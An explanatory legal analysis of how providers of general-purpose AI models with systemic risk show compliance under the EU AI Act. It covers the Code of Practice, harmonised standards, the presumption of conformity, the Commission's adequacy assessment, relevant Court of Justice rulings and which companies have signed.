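# From the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to harmonised standards for model evaluation

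## The duties, the Code and the standards bodies

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, with stricter rules for riskier applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build such applications, and its rules depend on what a model can do. Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU must evaluate them, which means testing their capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards to estimate the risk they pose. The legislators expected European technical standards to eventually describe how to do this, but none exists yet. Until one does, providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation and the Commission published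 on 10 July 2025.

### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that a model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, audio, images or video.

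The heavier duties apply to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk is roughly a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale and do significant harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", as shown by suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act.

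The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. Computation is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it from the training plan, before there is a finished model to test. Early estimates are useful because providers must notify the Commission once they know that they are developing a model above the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), for instance when better algorithms or hardware make the old figure misleading.

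A provider cannot easily leave the class by keeping a model to itself. Under the Act, a company that builds its own model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service has also placed the model on the market. An exception covers models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk.

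### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article together with the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. In outline, providers must:

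- evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or cause harm), so as to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate;
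- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The duties depend on one another. Evaluation supplies much of the evidence for the risk assessment, and a serious incident after release can reveal gaps in both. Cybersecurity is one of the duties because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training) can run the model without the provider's safeguards. Recital 115 mentions theft along with accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures.

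Only the evaluation duty comes with an instruction about method. Providers must evaluate in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This phrase is why standards matter so much for this part of the Act, but its two requirements can conflict. A standardised protocol has to be settled enough for different people to apply it in the same way and compare results, while the state of the art in testing AI models changes as the models do. The legislators did not specify in Article 55(1) whose protocols count, or what a provider should do where no standardised protocol exists for a given risk.

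Recital 114 adds some detail. It calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, and refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so it does not require an outside tester in every case. It also describes risk assessment as continuous, with monitoring after release and measures across the model's whole lifecycle. A single round of tests before launch, however good, would therefore not fulfil the duties. The Act leaves the number, type and required quality of tests to other documents.

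### Who does what

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. The final text of the 2026 amendments restates the Commission's exclusive competence (Council of the EU, 2026). The AI Office, which the Commission set up in January 2024 inside its department for digital policy, carries out the supervision. It receives documents from providers and talks to providers about compliance. It also organised the drafting of the Code.

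The AI Board represents the member states and has a mainly advisory role here. It contributes to the adequacy assessment, the published official judgement on whether a code of practice covers the legal duties it addresses. The AI Office and the Board originally made that assessment. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission now makes it, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

Providers are the companies that develop general-purpose models, or have them developed, and place them on the EU market under their own name. OpenAI, Google and Mistral are examples. Providers owe the four duties, and only they can sign the Code.

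CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, are non-profit bodies outside the EU institutions. They write technical standards for products ranging from toys to electrical equipment. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, draft the standards for the AI Act by consensus. A standard becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission has requested it to support an EU law, and it gains its legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

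The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, most of which are late. That request concerns a different chapter of the Act with different requirements, and a standard for high-risk systems would not by itself set out how a provider should evaluate a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

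### How codes came to stand in for standards

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models; the present arrangement was added late. The draft law was already under negotiation when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and proposed to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems through a later implementing act. The Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with general principles and specific requirements for what it called foundation models. Neither institution proposed codes of practice. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing binding "un-tested norms" for these models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, possibly followed by European standards.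 According to the chronology at European Sources Online, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. It included codes of practice. The three governments' paper probably influenced this outcome, but that is an inference, because the negotiations took place behind closed doors. The compromise kept duties in the law, as the Parliament wanted, and left the detail to a code that experts could write quickly, for use until the slower standards bodies had produced firmer standards.

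The Code was drafted quickly. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session in the autumn of 2024. The independent experts who chaired the working groups published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collecting written and oral comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Unlike drafting groups at CEN and CENELEC, the chairs did not need consensus, so they could keep a rule that many participants disliked. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers the Article 55 duties.

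### When the duties apply

Most of the dates below appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties start to apply |
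| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, is easy to miss because the European Commission's timeline entry for that date covers only regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that member states must set up. The deadline comes from Article 111(3), and the Commission confirms it in the material accompanying its guidelines for providers. Providers have two more years to comply for a model that was on the market on 1 August 2025, but must comply immediately for one launched a few days later. This grace period probably matters less for evaluation than it seems, since the newest models usually raise the most concern.

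Between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties were binding, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with providers how they assess and mitigate risk. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's notice about the August 2026 change, describes these dialogues as the Commission's first tool of choice and says the Commission expects to intensify them. The AI Office can now also request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover. According to the notice, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

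The Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators gave the late arrival of standards as one reason. They left Articles 51 to 55 and the 2027 deadline for older models unchanged, even though general-purpose models had no standard. The Code probably explains this difference. Providers of high-risk systems had neither finished standards nor much other guidance, whereas model providers had a detailed text that the authorities had assessed as adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

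### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 55(2), a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets the four duties, but only until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that complies with the standard is then presumed to meet the duties, as far as the standard covers them (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

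## What presumption of conformity means for a model provider

The presumption comes from Article 40(1) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current wording. If a general-purpose model conforms to a harmonised standard, or to parts of one, whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on models "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Section 2 contains the documentation and copyright duties of all model providers, and Section 3 the four duties for models with systemic risk.

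The second sentence of Article 55(2), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, repeats the rule for models with systemic risk in slightly different words. It grants the presumption to "providers" instead of models, which fits Article 55 better because providers run evaluations and report incidents. It also doesn't mention the Official Journal, where Article 40(1) explicitly requires a standard's reference to be published. The more natural reading is that both provisions describe the same presumption under the same condition, although Article 55(2) read alone could mean that a standard takes effect as soon as CEN and CENELEC publish it.

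A provider normally has to show the European Commission that it meets its duties, but with a presumption of conformity it only has to show that it followed the standard. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the Commission explains that the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". Standards remain voluntary, so a provider can prove compliance in another way. Following the Code also helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but does not shift the burden in this way.

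### From request to Official Journal reference

The procedure for harmonised standards is older than the AI Act and applies to products of all kinds. The EU's general law on standardisation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (EUR-Lex, 2012), sets it out. Only a standard that the Commission requested can be "harmonised", so a testing protocol that AI companies agreed among themselves would carry no presumption of conformity, however good it was. An international standard would not carry one either, unless CEN and CENELEC adopted it in response to a Commission request.

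The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which sets the required content and a deadline. It must first consult the standards organisations and EU-funded stakeholder groups, and put the draft to a committee of member states. For AI standards, it must also consult the AI Board and the Act's advisory forum. Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to issue requests "without undue delay". These must cover "all" the requirements for high-risk systems, but the duties for models only "as applicable", which may give the Commission some freedom over when to request a model standard. It has not yet requested one. Osborne Clarke was unsure whether the July 2026 amendments had deleted this clause, but the official text on EUR-Lex shows that they kept it and only added a subparagraph on standards that would serve both the AI Act and EU product law.

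CEN and CENELEC have one month to accept or refuse a request. Under a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, only representatives of national standards bodies may make that decision or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. According to the European Commission, its officials attend JTC 21 meetings as "European Counsellors". They can point out early that a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

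A finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference. Before that, the Commission and the standards organisations check whether the document meets the original request, and the Commission reviews whether it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission must publish the reference "without delay". A provider could therefore buy and apply a European standard for some time before the presumption existed. A referenced AI standard comes with an annex that matches each legal requirement to clauses of the standard. This annex is probably the most important page for a provider, because it shows which requirements the presumption is meant to cover.

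Article 41 allows the Commission to create the same presumption without CEN and CENELEC by issuing its own technical rules, called common specifications. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has requested a standard, the request has failed, for example through a refusal or a missed deadline, and no reference to a harmonised standard is expected to be published within a reasonable period. It has not requested a standard for models, so it cannot yet use this power for them.

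### Objection and withdrawal

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the law it supports, and must give a detailed explanation. The Commission consults the relevant committee or other experts and then decides. If it has not yet published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, it can publish it, publish it with a restriction, or refuse to publish it. If it has, it can keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. A restriction typically removes the presumption of conformity from only part of the standard. The Commission must announce its decision on its website, and can ask the standards organisation to revise the standard.

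Under Article 11, only a member state or the Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a standard. A researcher who discovers that a standard's tests miss a dangerous capability, or a provider that finds the tests useless, would have to persuade one of them to object. Article 11 was written for products that national authorities inspect, and it does not provide for the Commission to open a case on its own initiative. This suits models poorly, because the Commission's AI Office is their only supervisor and would often be the first to see that a standard had become outdated. The Commission could probably still amend its own publication decision.

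Withdrawal ends the presumption of conformity for every provider at once. Providers can still use the standard as evidence, but the Commission no longer has to disprove their compliance. Their duties under Article 55 do not change.

### How the Commission could rebut the presumption

Article 40(1) does not use the word "rebuttable", but the Commission's description of the presumption implies it by placing the burden of disproving conformity on the authority. The Act does not list what evidence would be enough to rebut the presumption, and no court has ruled on the point for AI models, because no standard for them exists. What follows is therefore inferred from the wording of the duties.

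The Commission's simplest argument would be that the provider did not follow the standard. Missing test logs would support this, as would evidence that the tested model differed from the released one. The presumption arises only if the provider followed the standard, so this argument would not, strictly speaking, be a rebuttal.

To rebut the presumption, a challenger has to show that the provider followed the standard and still failed in its duty. Suppose the AI Office tests a model itself and finds that it gives substantial help with a cyberattack, although the provider's own tests found no such help. This would be serious, but it would not by itself prove a breach of the duty to evaluate, because every test method misses something and Article 55(1)(a) requires a proper evaluation, not a correct prediction. Better evidence would be that other developers were routinely using stronger methods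 when the provider ran its tests, and that the provider knew this. The duty calls for state-of-the-art methods, but Recital 121, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, describes harmonised standards as only "normally expected" to reflect the state of the art. A standard that was up to date when the Commission referenced it could fall behind within a year, and a provider following it would become easier to challenge as new testing methods appeared.

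Internal documents could matter even more than test results. If staff warned that the prescribed tests were too weak for a particular model and managers released it anyway, the provider could hardly claim that following the standard was enough. A serious incident after release could also be useful evidence, mainly about whether the provider had mitigated the risk.

The Commission would have to choose between rebutting the presumption for one provider, which can concern its past conduct, and restricting or withdrawing the reference to the standard, which affects all providers but only from then on. When the fault is in the standard, restricting or withdrawing the reference seems fairer, and a provider that had relied on it in good faith would have a strong argument against a fine.

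### What partial coverage leaves open

The words "to the extent that" probably limit the presumption more than the possibility of rebuttal does, because a standard need not cover all of Article 55. For example, a hypothetical standard on adversarial testing might prescribe who may run the tests, how much time and access to the model they get, how they choose their attacks, and how they record the results, but include no criterion for how much risk is acceptable. That criterion would still be missing even if the Commission published the standard's reference without restriction and a provider followed every clause.

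| Duty in Article 55(1) | What the hypothetical standard covers | Result for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Model evaluation | Conducting and documenting adversarial tests | Presumed met for adversarial testing; other evaluations remain for the provider to justify |
| (b) Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Nothing, though test results are useful evidence | No presumption |
| (c) Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Nothing | No presumption |
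| (d) Cybersecurity of the model and its infrastructure | Nothing | No presumption |

Suppose the testers get working instructions for an attack on a power grid in 3 of 100 attempts. The provider records this accurately, decides that 3% is low enough, and releases the model. The Commission would find it hard to criticise the testing, but it could still conclude that the provider had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under point (b), with the provider's own records as the main evidence. It would not have to rebut the presumption of conformity, because the presumption does not cover that duty.

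The standard could also cover only part of point (a). If its methods were suitable only for cyberattacks, the presumption would not extend to tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Automated capability tests or studies with human participants would also fall outside it. A provider would have to check coverage by duty, type of test and type of risk, and the standard's annex might not be detailed enough to settle every case.

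Regulation 1025/2012 does not restrict standards to test methods. Its definition of a technical specification includes levels of quality, performance and safety, and applies to processes and systems as well as products. Standards writers could therefore add a risk criterion if they could agree on one. Without it, the provider and the Commission would still have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, which is the most contested judgement. The provider would also need a way to show that it complies with the other duties. Whether it could still use the Code for them depends on how one reads the words "until a harmonised standard is published" in Article 55(2).

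### High-risk systems get more from a standard

A standard can affect the procedure a company must complete before it may sell a high-risk AI system. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, this assessment must involve a notified body, an outside certification organisation that a member state has designated.

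Article 43 links conformity assessment to standards most directly for biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. A provider may choose between an internal check and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where available. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. Following the standard can therefore save a provider the fees and delay of outside certification. The benefit is smaller for the other listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, because their providers use the internal check in any case. AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in the law for that product.

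Providers of general-purpose models have no conformity assessment to pass, and no outside body certifies a model before release, so a standard cannot make certification easier. The European Commission describes providers' duties as continuing work to assess and mitigate risk. The presumption of conformity can help providers only when they deal with their supervisor, or later in court.

National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, so a company selling in many member states may face authorities that interpret a vague requirement differently. A referenced standard gives them all the same starting point. A model provider deals only with the Commission, so it does not need this protection.

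The July 2026 amendments made the contrast less sharp. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office is now also the exclusive supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include systems related to regulated products and those that courts or law enforcement use. If a system under the AI Office's supervision is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body. A company could therefore need outside certification for its system even though nobody certifies the model inside it.

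### Does the presumption matter if the Commission is also the enforcer?

The Commission would request the standard, review it, publish its reference and then supervise the providers that follow it. The presumption arguably adds very little here, because an authority that has just approved an evaluation method is unlikely to punish a company for using it, whoever bears the burden of proof. Providers following the Code already get much of this reassurance in practice. The presumption may also shift the burden of proof less than it seems to. In competition law, the Commission has to prove an infringement before it can impose a fine, and the same principle probably applies to fines under the AI Act, with or without a standard.

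The opposite answer is that the presumption matters when the provider and the Commission disagree. Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate that its own means are adequate. A provider with a presumption need not argue the covered points again, and the Commission has to explain, with evidence, why compliance with the standard was not enough. If the Commission imposed a fine without doing so, the provider could ask the EU courts to annul the decision. The presumption also limits sudden changes of policy. New officials might expect more of an evaluation than their predecessors did, but they cannot simply treat the standard as insufficient while the reference to it is in force. To withdraw the reference after an objection, the Commission would have to use a procedure in which member states vote.

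Each answer seems right in a different situation. Most supervision takes place in technical discussions, where a provider wants to know what the AI Office expects, and a clear text helps there whether or not it carries a presumption. The presumption is valuable in formal disputes, which are rarer, and only for duties that the standard covers. A provider with a large EU business might still pay a good deal for that protection, since fines can reach 3% of global turnover. In the hypothetical above, however, the dispute would probably be about the decision to release, which the presumption would not cover.

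The double role also creates a risk for the public, because the authority that should notice if a standard is too lenient is the one that approved it. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN-CENELEC) also calls for a permanent assessment structure inside the Commission, with experts from several disciplines, to replace the current system of consultants. This would be particularly useful for models, since no national authority could catch a mistake through its own inspections.

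### The Court of Justice on harmonised standards

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but a standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. This had long been unclear until the Court of Justice decided *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) in October 2016. An Irish company had supplied crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the rock contained pyrite. In the resulting dispute, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret a harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it could interpret the standard as part of EU law, mainly because the Commission requests and supervises such standards and publishes their references.

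The Court also limited the presumption's effect, ruling that a national court deciding a private contract dispute did not have to presume that goods complying with the standard were of merchantable quality. The same reasoning would probably apply to AI models, so if a bank bought access to a model, suffered a loss and sued its supplier under contract law, the supplier could not win merely by pointing to a presumption under the AI Act.

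*James Elliott* means that the EU courts can decide what a clause of a model standard requires. The question would most likely reach them by a different route from the Irish case. Because the Commission enforces the rules for models, a provider would challenge a Commission decision directly before the EU's General Court, which would interpret the standard to decide the case. National courts would refer questions mainly in private disputes. The EU courts can also review a Commission decision to publish or withdraw a reference to a standard, but a company or an association would have to show standing, which is often difficult.

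In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell these documents, and the General Court had agreed with it in 2021. The Court of Justice set aside that judgment. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people may need to read them to check whether a product complies with the law. The case was about the EU's rules on access to documents, and the Court did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright.

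If the standard were free to read, independent researchers and civil-society groups could compare the testing it requires of providers with what providers publish. Because anyone could read it, the drafters would have to leave out dangerous technical details and test questions that a model could learn in advance.

The ruling has also made standards harder to produce. Many European standards build on texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC, which depend partly on sales for income. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that nobody had offered the Commission an ISO- or IEC-based harmonised standard for referencing since March 2024, and that litigation between those bodies and the Commission was continuing. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) blames an increasing "judicialisation" of standards for delays and for companies'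 reluctance to take part. It wants a legal basis for compensating organisations that lose income. BusinessEurope is an interested party, but the halt in ISO- and IEC-based standards suggests that the problem is real.

The Commission has so far accepted the principle of free access. Guillaume Roty, head of its standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that the revision of the standardisation rules should implement the Court's rulings, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, in the Brussels Times, reports that it would make standards developed under EU law available free in dedicated repositories. This would affect about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards, according to *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, from the Romanian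 news site Gândul.

Other parts of the proposal would change how providers obtain a presumption of conformity. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission could use interim outputs of the standards process to support conformity. A provider might then get some legal benefit before a standard was complete. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the Commission could set binding deadlines and send certain requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI. For model evaluation, that might allow an organisation with more experience of testing AI models to draft the standard. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, and until they do, a request for a model standard would follow the existing procedure.

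## What it means to rely on the Code in the meantime

The first sentence of Article 55(2) lets providers of models with systemic risk "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet the four duties. Article 53(4) gives every model provider the same option for the documentation and copyright duties. Following the Code does not change a company's legal duties, but it gives the company a ready-made way to show the Commission that it meets them.

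Relying on the Code is very useful in practice because the duties are so general. Without a code, a provider would have to decide what an "adequate" level of cybersecurity means for its model and then persuade the AI Office that it was right. A provider that relies on the Code can point to a written commitment and to records showing that it met it.

The Act refers to providers that "adhere" to a code and does not mention signatures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code treats signing as the way to adhere. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and sends it to the AI Office. A company that followed every measure without signing would probably still have to explain how it complies, like any other non-signatory, although its explanation could be short.

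### Does the Code give a presumption of conformity?

Some lawyers have written that signing the Code creates a presumption of compliance. The French law firm UGGC Avocats advised in a note on the Code's publication that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance" with the duties it covers. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early 2025 article on the second draft, likewise claims that adherence gives signatories a presumption of conformity once the AI Office has found a code adequate.

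The first sentence of Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on codes, but the second grants the presumption of conformity only for compliance with harmonised standards. Article 53(4) has the same structure. The legislators extended the presumption to common specifications in Article 41, so they could have done the same for codes. In July 2026, they explained in recital 41 of the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, that codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". This should have ended any remaining doubt. A recital is not binding by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and this one agrees with the text.

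According to the list of objectives in the Code's Safety and Security Chapter (European Commission (2025)), adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A code containing this caveat could in theory still carry a presumption, because a presumption that the Commission can rebut is not conclusive evidence either. The case against a presumption therefore rests on Article 55(2) and the recital rather than on this caveat.

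A business reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that signing the Code gives a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code". It adds that this brings less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods.

### Why the difference may be small in practice

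With a standard, the AI Office would first ask whether the provider had followed it, and it will ask signatories nearly the same question about the Code. When the European Commission invited companies to sign, it announced that it would focus its enforcement on monitoring signatories' adherence. If a signatory had done everything in the Code, the burden of proof would be close to reversed. The Commission would have to explain why a text it had publicly judged adequate was not good enough in this case, and the provider could invoke the protection of legitimate expectations, a principle of EU law under which an authority may have to honour precise assurances it has given.

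The Code may protect a provider more broadly than a standard would. Its Safety and Security Chapter covers all four duties in Article 55, while a standard on adversarial testing would give a presumption of conformity for only part of one duty. No standard for models exists, so a signatory's competitors currently have no such presumption either.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary supervision, but the Commission promised only to focus on adherence to the Code, not to treat adherence as sufficient. The promise is also enforcement policy, which the Commission can change without amending the Act. Because the Code includes the "conclusive evidence" caveat, a provider would struggle to show that it had received a precise assurance, especially where the Code leaves a decision to the provider's judgement. The lack of a presumption of conformity would therefore matter most if the Commission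 argued that the Act required more of a particular model than the Code did. The Commission has not yet publicly made that argument against a signatory.

### The adequacy assessment of August 2025

The Commission published its opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission concluded the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*, the Commission also found that the Code contributes to the proper application of the Act, and noted that the Code remained subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation. The AI Board assessed the Code separately, and the Commission now states on its web page that both bodies consider it an adequate voluntary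 tool.

Under Article 56(6), the test for such an assessment is whether a code "covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The test concerns the code's text, so the Commission did not have to establish that the Code's measures reduce risk by any particular amount, and it did not examine any company's conduct. A provider can therefore conclude from a positive assessment that the Code addresses the right duties, but not that its own way of carrying out the measures will pass.

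The Commission's assessment of the Code also has a weaker legal form than a decision to reference a standard. It is an opinion, which under the EU treaties has no binding force and which companies normally cannot challenge in court. The Commission must keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives, so it could later change its view. The Act contains no rule for providers that relied on the Code before such a change, though a fine for that period would be hard to defend.

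### The power to give a code general validity

The original Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to "approve" a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding Commission measure on which a committee of member states votes. The Act never defined general validity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* discusses two possible meanings. Approval might have made the Code binding on all model providers, including those that refused to sign, just as the German state can extend a collective wage agreement to every employer in a sector. Or it might merely have confirmed the Code's recognition across the EU, as with codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

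The July 2026 amendments removed this power. In the official text, the new paragraph 6 covers only monitoring and the adequacy assessment. In recital 41, the legislators explain that they removed implementing powers from several provisions, including Article 56(6), because a code with such limited legal effect does not need formal approval. *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, an online copy of the amended article, omits the sentence on general validity. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new law still shows that sentence, but in red to mark it as deleted. A reader who copies the text without the colours could easily conclude that the power survives.

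A different power remains in Article 56(9), which lets the Commission adopt binding common rules on the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. It is unclear whether the date applies to both conditions. If it does, the power has lapsed, because the Code was ready and had received a positive assessment by then. If it applies only to the first, a future negative assessment could still lead to binding rules. Article 56(9) also still refers to an assessment by the AI Office, although Article 56(6) now gives that task to the Commission.

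The legislators left a more awkward remnant in the third sentence of Article 55(2). It requires alternative adequate means of compliance from any provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code "or" does not comply with a harmonised standard. The word "approved" also appears in Article 53(4) and in Article 89, which lets the AI Office monitor adherence to such codes. If it means approved by implementing act, no code has been approved, and since July 2026 none can be. Every signatory would then have to demonstrate alternative means, and the right to rely on a code in the first sentence of Article 55(2) would be worthless.

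EU courts tend to avoid readings that deprive a provision of its effect, so "approved" most likely now means "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 supports this, because it states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). The recital cites Article 53(4) and Article 54(2), but the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2) instead of Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives whom non-European providers must appoint.

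The word "or" in the same sentence needs similar treatment. No harmonised standard exists, so no provider can comply with one. Read literally, the sentence would therefore require even a provider that adheres to an approved code to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. It makes sense only if it applies to providers that follow neither a code nor a standard.

### Who has signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies as the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, with xAI mentioned separately. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

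The European Commission's list of signatories has changed in both size and membership. The company Accexible, for example, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's FAQ, and the list doesn't include reasons why a name was removed. The large companies that Euronews named in 2025 are all still listed. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because the Safety and Security Chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. A smaller provider may also sign that chapter voluntarily, but should then specify which of its models the measures will apply to.

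Three well-known companies have made different choices. The table assumes that each provides a model with systemic risk to which the duties already apply.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and Security only | None |
| Proof for the Article 55 duties | Adherence to the Code | Adherence to the Code | Alternative adequate means |
| Proof for documentation and copyright | Adherence to the Code | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means |
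| Supervision the Commission has announced | Focus on adherence | Focus on adherence for safety and security; other proof for the rest | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | Yes | Yes, for safety and security | None |

OpenAI has the simplest position, since it has to show that it carries out what it signed. According to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), the company published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code shortly before enforcement began. Signatories also have a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which aims to have the Code applied consistently. In its FAQ, the Commission acknowledged that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time, and promised that it would not necessarily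 treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented them as having broken their commitments. The FAQ sets no end date for this leniency, but the Commission justified it by the Code's recent publication, a reason that is now much weaker.

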